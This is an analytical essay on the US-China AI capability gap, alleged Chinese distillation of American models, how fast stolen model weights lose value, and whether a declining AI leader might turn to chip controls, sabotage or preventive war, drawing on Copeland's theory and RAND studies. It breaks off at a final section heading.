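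CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school exams. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together. A model's chance of solving a task then depends only on the difference between the two:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a one-half chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 therefore had about twelve times the odds of solving any task.

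DeepSeek's own test results put the same model only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is the better guide, even though CAISI belongs to one of the two rival governments, because it committed to its tests in advance, while DeepSeek chose which tests to report. CAISI also included private tests, which developers cannot easily prepare a model for. DeepSeek's model solved 97 per cent of the problems on one competition mathematics test, and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. The gap was wider on a private test of translating software between programming languages, where DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

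The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* covers open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model.

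That rule shortens the lag because it counts a statistical tie as having caught up. The average gap in ability was 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the same gap can be measured as almost seven months of progress instead of four. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 argues that the problem arises because companies release new models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. Counting from the next stronger American model makes the gap too short, while counting from the next weaker one makes it too long. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to both countries' results and compare those.

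The lag between open and closed models also depends on the skill. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that leading open models trailed closed models by four to seven months on hacking tasks. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

| Comparison | Evaluator | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 |
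| The same model on DeepSeek's chosen tests | DeepSeek's data, as CAISI reads them | about 2 |
| Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Best open and closed models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 |
| Open and closed models at hacking, mid-2026 | UK AISI, in Clark | 4 to 7 |

Kimi K3, the model that Axios credited with erasing the American lead, was still well behind the best American models at hacking, a skill with obvious military uses, when the two governments' institutes tested it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best American models took full control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models got past step 28.

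Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, and the percentages have been falling. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put Anthropic's top model 2.7 per cent ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), measured 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, gave about 3 per cent in October and called that the lowest on record, but Stanford's March figure was lower, so these organisations are evidently measuring different things.

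Gaps between percentage scores also shrink when tests are too easy. On CAISI's scale, going from 97 to 99 per cent correct triples the odds of success, as does going from 50 to 75 per cent. A two-point gap on an easy test can therefore reflect the same difference in ability as a 25-point gap on a harder one.

Together, the estimates suggest that Chinese models were four to eight months behind for most of 2026. The lag had probably narrowed since 2025, at least in hacking, but the estimates show no steady fall since 2023. They all compare released models, so they miss any gap between unreleased ones. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a curve of one internal measure late in 2026, but laboratories rarely share such data, as Kaplan (2026) remarks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

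### What Chinese companies have copied

In April 2026 the White House accused China of running "industrial-scale" campaigns to extract the abilities of American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar complaints about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax earlier in the year. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI gave a fuller account that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and got around American companies' restrictions by sending requests through resellers called "transfer stations". The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from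 Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They think the Chinese government probably knew.

The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. This cannot be right as stated, because R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 only that August. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry rejects the whole charge as "groundless" and attributes the country's progress to "scientific and technological self-reliance".

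Some support for the charge comes from people close to the Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better American safeguards against distillation. Such safeguards would hardly delay a company that was not distilling. However, the source is anonymous, and a company that is late with a product has reasons to blame the Americans.

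The six companies are accused of distillation, not of stealing weights. Even if every charge is true, the loss is slower and less complete than if a whole model had been stolen. The clearest legal case involves know-how. In 2024, Axios reports, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking trade secrets about AI and passing them to two firms in China. In written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Yusuf Mahmood groups distillation with the older methods of theft and espionage. He describes all of them as "inherently escalatory" because, taken to their limit, they would involve substantial help from China's security services. Officials who accept this forecast of what China might do will expect larger losses than any they have yet seen.

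### How much of China's progress comes from copying

The American agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. The analysts Osmonbekov interviewed give more credit to Chinese engineering. A language model compares each piece of a text with all the others, a step called attention, which requires much more computation as texts get longer. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group says that Chinese laboratories found ways to make these calculations about ten times simpler because they had too few chips to use the wasteful method. Both explanations can be true, since a company can distil its training data and also design a more efficient model.

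Late in 2026 American companies were blocking distillation more effectively, and a new US rule restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes distillation and the use of chips overseas as tactics the Chinese companies had "long relied on". According to the Business Times, Moonshot expected to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it lost all its overseas computing power. Rented American chips may therefore have mattered as much to Moonshot as distillation did, and renting them had been legal.

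Z.AI's experience is more mixed. The loss of distillation helped delay GLM-5.5, but that same month Z.AI released GLM-5.4, based on an older model with 750 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size. If so, engineering can make up for part of the loss of distillation.

The agencies date the distillation campaigns from late 2024, but Chinese models were already only months behind American ones before then. Lawful imitation, open publication and domestic research must have produced most of that earlier progress, unless distillation began well before the agencies think. Staying that close became harder after late 2024, when the frontier began to advance more than twice as fast, and distillation may have helped the Chinese companies do it.

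Copying by distillation also seems to leave gaps in the follower's abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. A plausible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against dangerous requests, which the British and American institutes switched off for their tests. A distiller using the public version would collect many examples of ordinary programming but very few of hacking. The abilities that matter most to an army could then be among the last that a follower gains through distillation, whereas a thief who took the weights would get them all at once.

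### How fast a stolen model ages

On Epoch AI's index, a stolen model falls behind the frontier by about 14 points a year. It would fall behind by 6 points a year if the frontier followed the trend for the older type of model, which does not reason step by step before answering.

A stolen model also loses value as it becomes cheaper to build an equally good one. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had generally estimated. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, training an equally good model would take a sixth as much computing power a year later.

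Other estimates vary widely. The eight-month halving time that RAND's researchers cited is equivalent to slightly less than threefold a year, for the period up to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the computing power needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that this result depends mainly on a few models, such as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of computing power to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could easily match them with much less. This is a good objection to using the result to estimate the pace of research at the best laboratories. It matters less for estimating how soon a follower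 can match a particular model, however inefficiently that model was trained.

Suppose the follower can use a tenth as much computing power for training as the leader used for the model the follower might steal. The table shows how long the follower would have to wait before it could train an equally good model itself.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait in months |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 |
| 6 times | 15 |
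| 16 times | 10 |
| 60 times | 7 |

With a sixfold gain, stealing the weights saves the follower about fifteen months, after which it could have built the same thing itself. This assumes that the follower learns of each improvement as soon as anyone makes it. If the leader can keep its best methods secret, the wait is longer and the stolen weights are worth more. Fast algorithmic progress therefore makes stolen weights lose their value sooner but raises the value of stolen know-how, which is harder to guard. Kaplan says computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which favours the leader.

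Progress is also uneven, so the timing of a theft matters. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, treats the model as a leap of about eight months' progress in two months. A stolen copy of its predecessor would have fallen eight months' progress behind in those two months, so a thief would have gained much more by waiting until after the leap. The next model in Anthropic's regular series, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on the earlier trend, so the leap does not show that progress in general had accelerated.

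### One theft and a theft every year

An example with invented numbers shows how the size of the lead depends on the rate of theft. Suppose that published research, staff moving between companies and independent discovery bring every new method to the follower within nine months. The follower can then always do what the leader could do nine months earlier, so its lag never exceeds nine months. Suppose also that its own research is half as fast as the leader's. When it is less than nine months behind, the methods it lacks have not reached it yet, and it falls another half a month behind every month.

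Now the follower steals the leader's best model. By the time the follower has the copy running, the leader has advanced a little, so the lag is two months, down from nine. The lag then grows by half a month per month and is back to nine months after fourteen months.

If a rival steals a new model every year, its lag grows from two months to eight before the next theft cuts it back to two. The average lag is five months.

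| Rate of theft | Range of the lag in months | Average lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 |
| One every two years | 2 to 9 | 7 |
| One a year | 2 to 8 | 5 |
| One every six months | 2 to 5 | 3.5 |

Stealing more often does not put the follower ahead, because the follower can pass the leader only by doing research faster. The leader's loss also comes mostly at the start. Once thefts happen every year, the average lead stays at five months, so the leader is worse off than it would be without them but no longer declining. An official who saw the lead drop from nine months to two would be badly mistaken to assume that it would keep falling at that rate.

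In this example, distillation would lower the maximum lag, perhaps from nine months to seven, instead of causing sudden drops, because a company can do it every day. The measured gap between Chinese and American models has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, but this variation is not evidence of theft, because ordinary model releases on either side also make the gap jump.

The leader's continued progress protects it against theft, because a stolen model goes out of date. If AI stopped improving, a stolen model would stay current, and one theft would end the lead permanently, as with the atomic bomb.

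### When the stolen model does research

A stolen model could also speed up the follower's own research, since developers increasingly use AI to build AI, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. That benefit might outlast the model. The example omits it by treating the model as a product that the follower uses while its researchers carry on as before.

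If the follower continues to do research at half the leader's pace, the leader makes up the loss from a single theft in just over a year. But if the copy raises the follower's pace to match the leader's, the lag stays at two months permanently. If the follower's pace rises to one and a quarter times the leader's, it gains a quarter of a month every month, draws level after eight months, and then takes the lead.

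The follower is unlikely to gain that much from the theft, however, because the leader has the same model and started using it earlier. To become the faster of the two, the follower would have to make better use of the model than the leader does. Its computing power also limits how many copies it can run. Osmonbekov cites a White House estimate that the United States has 74 per cent of the world's computing power. If research came to depend mainly on how many AI systems a country could run, the leader would keep a large advantage even after the follower stole its weights. The follower could reduce that advantage with more efficient methods, which Chinese companies have shown some talent for developing.

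The leader's own use of AI might instead make the theft trivial. Suppose that self-improving systems quadruple the leader's pace of research while the follower, with its two-month-old copy, continues at half the leader's old pace. The gap, measured in months of progress at the leader's old pace, then grows by three and a half months every month. The leader needs two months instead of fourteen to regain everything it lost.

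There is some evidence that the leading companies are speeding up. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR, an independent monitoring group, found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

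If the leader's pace doubled, a five-month lead would equal nearly 12 points on Epoch AI's index, more than the 10.5 points in a nine-month lead at the present pace. The leader could then suffer a theft every year and still be further ahead in ability than before the thefts began. But a theft just before research speeds up could give the follower the system it needs to speed up as well, so the same file might be nearly worthless or extremely valuable depending on the month it leaked.

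### Stagnation, oscillation or a weaker base

Copeland's three forms of decline distinguish these losses fairly well. He gives the outward diffusion of a leader's techniques as an example of entrenched stagnation, the deep and lasting kind of decline. Lawful imitation in AI is this sort of diffusion, and no government can stop most of it. But a leader that keeps inventing at the same pace while others copy it nine months later keeps its nine-month lead and is not stagnating. Diffusion puts the leader in decline only when its techniques spread faster than before or it runs out of new ones.

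A single theft looks more like a power oscillation. Copeland had in mind a rival's success in arming or finding allies, but stealing a model has a similar effect. The follower gains quickly, the gain wears off, and the leader can do something about it. Repeated theft is harder to classify. It could last for decades, like stagnation, but unlike a rival's larger population, it depends on access that the leader might be able to cut off. For Copeland's purposes, that possibility should matter more than how long the theft could last, because a state that can stop its losses by changing its policy does not face an inevitable decline.

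The remaining form is the grave one, in which a state is militarily strong but has less economic and potential power than its rival. Copeland did not think the United States was in this position when he discussed China in 2000. According to Wei, he noted that China's economy had grown two or three times as fast as any other great power's since the 1980s, and that at that rate its output would overtake America's within decades. But China still had a weak industrial base, with 80 per cent of its people working in agriculture. He thought even its potential power was inferior, because its population was too large for its resources and its technology was backward. A hard line would have risked a new cold war over a threat that did not yet exist.

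Much of this description is now out of date. China has the world's largest manufacturing sector and generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Its population, which Copeland counted as a burden, is about four times as large as America's, though it is ageing and has begun to shrink. His assessment of technology has held up best, at least at the frontier, where the best AI models are still American. If copying removed that advantage, American leaders might conclude that nothing offset China's industrial strength and that they faced Copeland's grave case. Chinese industry would be the cause of that decline, and AI theft would only have made it harder to ignore.

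How serious this is depends on how much of national power comes from AI. Suppose that the AI lead accounts for a tenth of America's total advantage over China and that the advantage shrinks in proportion to the lead. Annual theft, which cuts the average lead from nine months to five, would then reduce the total advantage by about 4 per cent. If the AI lead accounted for half of the advantage, the reduction would be about 22 per cent. One government might regard the loss as a setback for its software industry, but a government that believed AI would soon decide wars by itself would use a still higher share and see a deep decline.

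### Depth, inevitability and duration

Copying alone causes only a shallow decline, because it brings the rival close to parity in AI and no further. A state that expects its lead to settle at two to five months has lost something valuable, but Copeland's declining states feared becoming much weaker than their rivals. Theft could contribute to such a fall only if the rival were stronger in other respects, or if the stolen model let the rival do research faster than the leader. The hacking results suggest that the leader has so far lost less of its advantage in military skills than the headline figures imply.

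Whether decline is inevitable has to be judged separately for each channel. Some lawful diffusion is almost certain under any policy short of extreme secrecy. Losses through distillation looked nearly as certain in July 2026, when Kimi K3 appeared, but much less so in November, after American companies and the US government had tightened access. Reports of delays at Chinese companies rest largely on unnamed sources, and those companies may find ways around the new barriers, as they did with the old ones. Even so, a decline that a few months of new policy apparently slowed is hard to call inevitable.

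Duration is the least certain of the three. With the invented figures above, one theft matters for fourteen months, and annual thefts matter until fourteen months after the last one. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, the computing power needed to match a stolen model falls to an eighth over those fourteen months, so the advantage from any one theft is hard to prolong. The leader would suffer a lasting loss only if the follower used the stolen model to make its own research permanently faster, and for that the follower would need chips as well as weights.

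## What a declining AI leader could do, from tighter security to attack

Copeland expects a declining state to choose the mildest policy that could stop its losses, and to go to war only if nothing milder would work. Before going to war, a leader whose AI models leak to its rival could guard its models better, block distillation, restrict the rival's access to chips, sabotage its projects or provoke a crisis.

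### Guarding the models

Securing model weights carries almost no risk of war, because it gives a rival little to fear. The political scientist Karl Mueller makes a similar point about protective measures in general in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Mueller argues that most protective measures add little offensive power that could alarm a rival. But the leader has to spend money and accept slower research in advance, and an adversary can look for any remaining weak point.

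Tighter security could benefit the leader even if it slowed research considerably. In the previous section's invented example, a theft every year cut the average lead from nine months to five. Security that stopped every theft would restore the nine months, and the leader would still benefit if the precautions slowed its research by up to about 44 per cent. At that point, nine months of slower progress equal five months at the old pace. A private company would never accept a slowdown close to that size, because the slowdown would hurt the company while much of the benefit went to the country as a whole.

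Security cannot stop lawful imitation or undo an earlier theft. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare for a bad outcome instead of trying to win the race. It would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. In Copeland's terms, this makes the decline shallower, since a state that can withstand its rival's AI loses less by falling behind.

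### Blocking distillation and restricting chips

On 21 July 2026, four days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3 and of getting access to restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot denied that K3 owed its performance to distillation.

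Sanctions might deter the next distillation campaign, but they could not take back K3, because Moonshot had published its weights. By late August Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about offering K3 on their cloud services, and wanted up to 30 per cent of the revenue. American companies might help spread a model that their government attributed to theft. Copeland's theory treats a state as a single actor that weighs its own decline, but America's AI lead belongs mostly to private companies, and some of them could profit from the erosion of that lead.

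Chip controls limit what a follower can do with a model once it has one. On 19 November 2026, the United States extended them to chips that Chinese companies use remotely. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) wants to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million on the government's scale of chip performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Since developers train frontier models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, the rule should cover any site where a Chinese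 company could train one. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company.

The same rule abolished the export-control category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had never enforced. Export licences were unlikely to stop anyone from stealing weights, and chips are easier to police because someone has to ship them.

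The rule had an immediate effect on Moonshot. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that the company gave up a plan to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year if it loses all its overseas computing power. The average age of its newest model would then rise from three months to six, putting Moonshot about three months further behind on average, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before.

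The rule does nothing about chips already in China or those that Chinese manufacturers make. American policy has also loosened at times. In January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the bureau began deciding case by case whether to license sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, instead of presuming that it would refuse. Leaders convinced that their country faced deep and inevitable decline would have been very unlikely to relax controls on the goods their rival most lacked. The main risk of war from chip controls comes from the fear they may create in China.

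### Covert sabotage

Sabotage is the first step that uses force or something close to it. Mueller's list of possible targets includes laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. The methods include hacking, explosives and assassination, and states have used or considered most of them against nuclear programmes. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010.

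A saboteur could slow a follower's research by corrupting its training runs or damaging its cooling systems. But the saboteur could not be sure of deleting a stolen model, because the thief can keep offline copies. The follower's engineers would also repair the damage and look harder for intruders. Sabotage therefore delays the follower only temporarily, and the delay helps a leader more if its own research is accelerating.

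Some forms of sabotage require so few resources that a government might try them even with little hope of success. Mueller points out that defences do much less to discourage such attempts. Threats of retaliation also deter a government less if it expects not to be identified.

Retaliation in kind could hurt the leader more than the follower. Mueller compares the losing side in an AI race to a chess player who would gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. A leader that starts an exchange of sabotage offers its rival this trade, although the American AI industry would be hard to cripple because it is large and varied. Shared dangers might give both sides a reason to hold back. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race mathematically as a series of games and finds that adding risks such as the misuse or spread of AI to the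 model could make cooperation possible.

A leader that falls behind can also steal its rival's technology. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. This option matters for Copeland's theory because it limits how far a former leader has to fall behind. If models are easy to steal, the United States could copy a superior Chinese model just as China could copy an American one. A government that expects to stay within a few months of its rival, whichever of them is ahead, has less reason to fight over who leads.

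### Provoking a crisis

A crisis over stolen AI would be harder to settle than the Cuban missile crisis, which ended with American aircraft photographing the Soviet missiles as they left on the decks of ships. If the leader demanded that its rival delete a stolen model, it could never confirm that no copy survived. It could also demand an end to spying, but states routinely deny spying and would continue if they thought they could get away with it.

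The leader could more easily check a promise about chips. In the same collection as Mueller, Miles Brundage discusses "compute accounting", in which inspectors would establish how a country had used most of its computing power. This is possible in principle because a chip can perform only so many calculations per second and the most advanced chips come from few suppliers. But the inspections would intrude deeply into China's economy and armed forces. The Chinese government might consider that a greater loss than a shrinking AI lead would be for American leaders, and the side that cares more about the outcome has an advantage in a crisis.

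A leader would also have to decide when to act. CNAS recommends that American officials rehearse the timing and method of a possible intervention against a Chinese AGI project, but warns that AGI might not arrive in a single event and that outsiders might not be able to observe its arrival. If the leader issued an ultimatum too early, it would risk war over a danger that might never appear. An ultimatum issued after a theft would come too late to prevent it.

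### What an attack would have to destroy

Bombing cannot take back a copied model. The weights fit on a few hard drives, and the rival can store copies in military bases, embassies and private homes. If the rival publishes them, as Moonshot did with K3, copies will soon be in many countries, including the leader's own. An attack could remove the advantage the model gives the rival only by destroying the computing power that runs the model and trains its successors.

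Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so an attacker would have to destroy far more chips to stop the follower using a stolen model than to delay its next one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the follower needs a twentieth of its chips to run the stolen model for its armed forces and half of them to train the next model on schedule. Destroying 60 per cent of the chips would delay the next model but leave eight times as many as the armed forces needed. To stop them using the stolen model, the attacker would have to destroy more than 95 per cent.

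Chinese companies also use some computing power in other countries. The leader would have to bomb neutral states to destroy it, but can cut off much of it with export licences.

Data centres are large and fixed, and they use a lot of electricity, so they are easier to find than a file. Iran already treated them as military targets in March 2026, when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Destroying chips would do more lasting harm to a state that could not buy replacements, so an attack combined with export controls might set China's AI companies back by years. If they could rebuild quickly, the war would gain the attacker only a short delay.

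The same reasoning appears in plans for peace. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that states make all AI research public and deliberately enter a condition of "mutually assured compute destruction". Hardware would be the main thing left to threaten once everyone had the research.

### The record of strikes on nuclear programmes

In June 1981, Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Iraq could not easily replace. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret, and outsiders learned how far it had got only after the Gulf War of 1991. The raid had not ended Iraq's nuclear programme, and it took that war and years of inspections to dismantle it. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or persuaded Saddam Hussein to try harder.

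Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites on a much larger scale in June 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes the damage as extensive and in many cases catastrophic. Estimates of the resulting delay differed. An early, low-confidence assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency found only a limited effect. *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, used later satellite images and found significant damage, but also possible routes to a covert weapons programme. *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium*, from the Polish research institute PISM, reports that the CIA thought Iran would need at least 12 to 24 months to build a first warhead. Some outside experts thought 8 to 12 months more realistic.

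The strikes did not remove the uranium. Before the attack, Iran had about 441 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to Scientific American. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought in March 2026 that almost half of Iran's stock had been in tunnels at Isfahan and was probably still there, according to Arab News' *Much of Iran's near-bomb-grade uranium likely to be in Isfahan* (2026). The tunnels were apparently the only target to escape serious damage.

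Nobody could check, because the inspectors had left. Axios' *What to know about Iran's uranium stockpiles* (2026) reports that the IAEA withdrew them for their safety after the attack, that Iran then suspended cooperation, and that Grossi said the agency had lost its "continuity of knowledge" about the uranium. The attack set back Iran's programme but left the attackers knowing less about what remained of it.

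Iran also still knew how to enrich uranium. Grossi told a Swiss newspaper that Iran's technical know-how "hasn't vanished" and that it could rebuild its centrifuges (The Washington Times, 2025). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of February 2026. In August, Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* reported that most of the highly enriched uranium was still near Isfahan.

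A strike on Chinese AI would face the same problems in a worse form. Bombs can destroy data centres, as they can centrifuge halls, but engineers can rebuild both. Model weights, like uranium, are small and easy to hide, but a lucky strike could bury or scatter Iran's fixed stock of uranium, whereas China could make any number of copies of a model. Know-how survives in both cases. The leader does have one advantage, because a model needs computing power for as long as its owner wants to use it, while a finished bomb needs no centrifuges.

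The attacker would probably also lose track of its rival's progress. American evaluators can measure how far China is behind largely because Chinese companies publish their models. Those companies would have good reason to stop publishing them after an attack, and American leaders would then have to guess how much of the lead they had recovered.

The most important difference is that neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons when its enemies attacked. Those enemies risked retaliation by missiles and terrorism, but not the loss of whole cities. An attack on China today would be more like the strike on its nuclear programme that American officials rejected in 1964. China had not yet tested a bomb, but the officials still thought the risks outweighed the gain.

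### When an attack would look worthwhile

In the most systematic study of whether AGI could lead states into preventive war, RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios. They conclude that such a war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

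The study's four variables, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, are the kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well different preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

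The variables overlap with Copeland's, but RAND's researchers give more weight to whether an attack would work. When a lead shrinks through copying, most of the variables make an attack less likely. Copying lets a rival nearly catch up rather than pull far ahead, bombing cannot retrieve the model, and a war with China would be ruinous. But the belief that conflict is inevitable could make an attack more likely. American officials who already expect a war over Taiwan, for example, might think it better to fight before China's armed forces had fully adopted the stolen technology.

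The finding about monopolies supports Copeland, because a state that attacks to keep a monopoly is a dominant state trying to avoid decline. One plausible reason for the difference is that a state with the only AGI would be more confident of winning. It would also know it had something to lose, whereas a state trying to stop a rival's project could still hope the project would fail.

The United States does not now have an AI monopoly, since China's systems are only months behind. If an American laboratory did build something that China could not match, one successful theft might end the monopoly overnight. To protect it, the United States would have to attack before any theft, when it could not yet cite one as justification and could not be sure that better security would fail.

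The study's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, says that preventive attacks, rather than war, are more likely as an attempt to keep a monopoly. This claim is weaker and perhaps more realistic. A government might sabotage or even bomb a data centre in the hope that its rival would not respond with all-out war.

### Nuclear retaliation and what leaders believe

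James Fearon, whose bargaining model explains preventive war as a commitment problem, argues in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection that AGI would not change the balance between nuclear powers enough to justify attacking. To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need to destroy all its enemy's weapons in one strike or stop nearly everything the enemy launched. Fearon thinks neither is likely, even with a far superior AI.

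A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. An AI might improve the plan, but it could not reliably estimate the odds of success. The target could also disconnect its control systems from outside networks, spread decoys or hide weapons abroad. A perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve, and the target could still smuggle a bomb into a port.

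Fearon's example of the consequences is North Korea, which has a minuscule economy and a population 7 per cent the size of America's. Its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has not been able to coerce it into giving them up. If so large an advantage gives the United States so little control over North Korea, a lead in AI should give either the United States or China little control over the other.

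Nuclear weapons weaken the case for preventive war by making the war far more destructive and the decline less severe. In Fearon's bargaining model, they limit how bad the later peace can become for the declining state, because a state that can destroy its rival's cities can refuse demands on matters of survival.

Nuclear weapons protect a declining leader less well when the stakes are smaller. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a state take territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital, and that a Chinese lead in targeting could make an attack on Taiwan easier. He also expects AI to spread the means of making biological weapons and to help outsiders sow distrust within a society. A declining leader could therefore lose allies, markets and influence while keeping its independence. Whether that counts as deep decline depends on what its government considers essential.

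Mueller objects that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Before launching a preventive attack, they must come to fear the rival's progress and then decide that force is a good answer. A government that thought its rival would soon be able to launch a disarming strike might attack, even if Fearon is right that such a strike is impossible. Mueller advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. He doubts that Washington can do much to limit such exaggeration, because AI companies have strong reasons to promise investors a revolution.

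A RAND exercise provides some evidence for this view. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought the first state to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response from the American government, which would have required bypassing its usual procedures. People in an exercise do not have to live with the results of their advice, so it is better evidence of how beliefs affect recommendations than of what a president would do.

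The two arguments can be reconciled. Mueller also thinks major wars will remain the easiest kind to deter, because everyone can see how destructive they would be. Even leaders who are badly wrong about AI can know what a nuclear weapon does to a city. Mistaken beliefs are more dangerous short of major war, where a leader might overestimate the benefit of a covert attack and underestimate the response.

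### Why crises are likelier than a planned war

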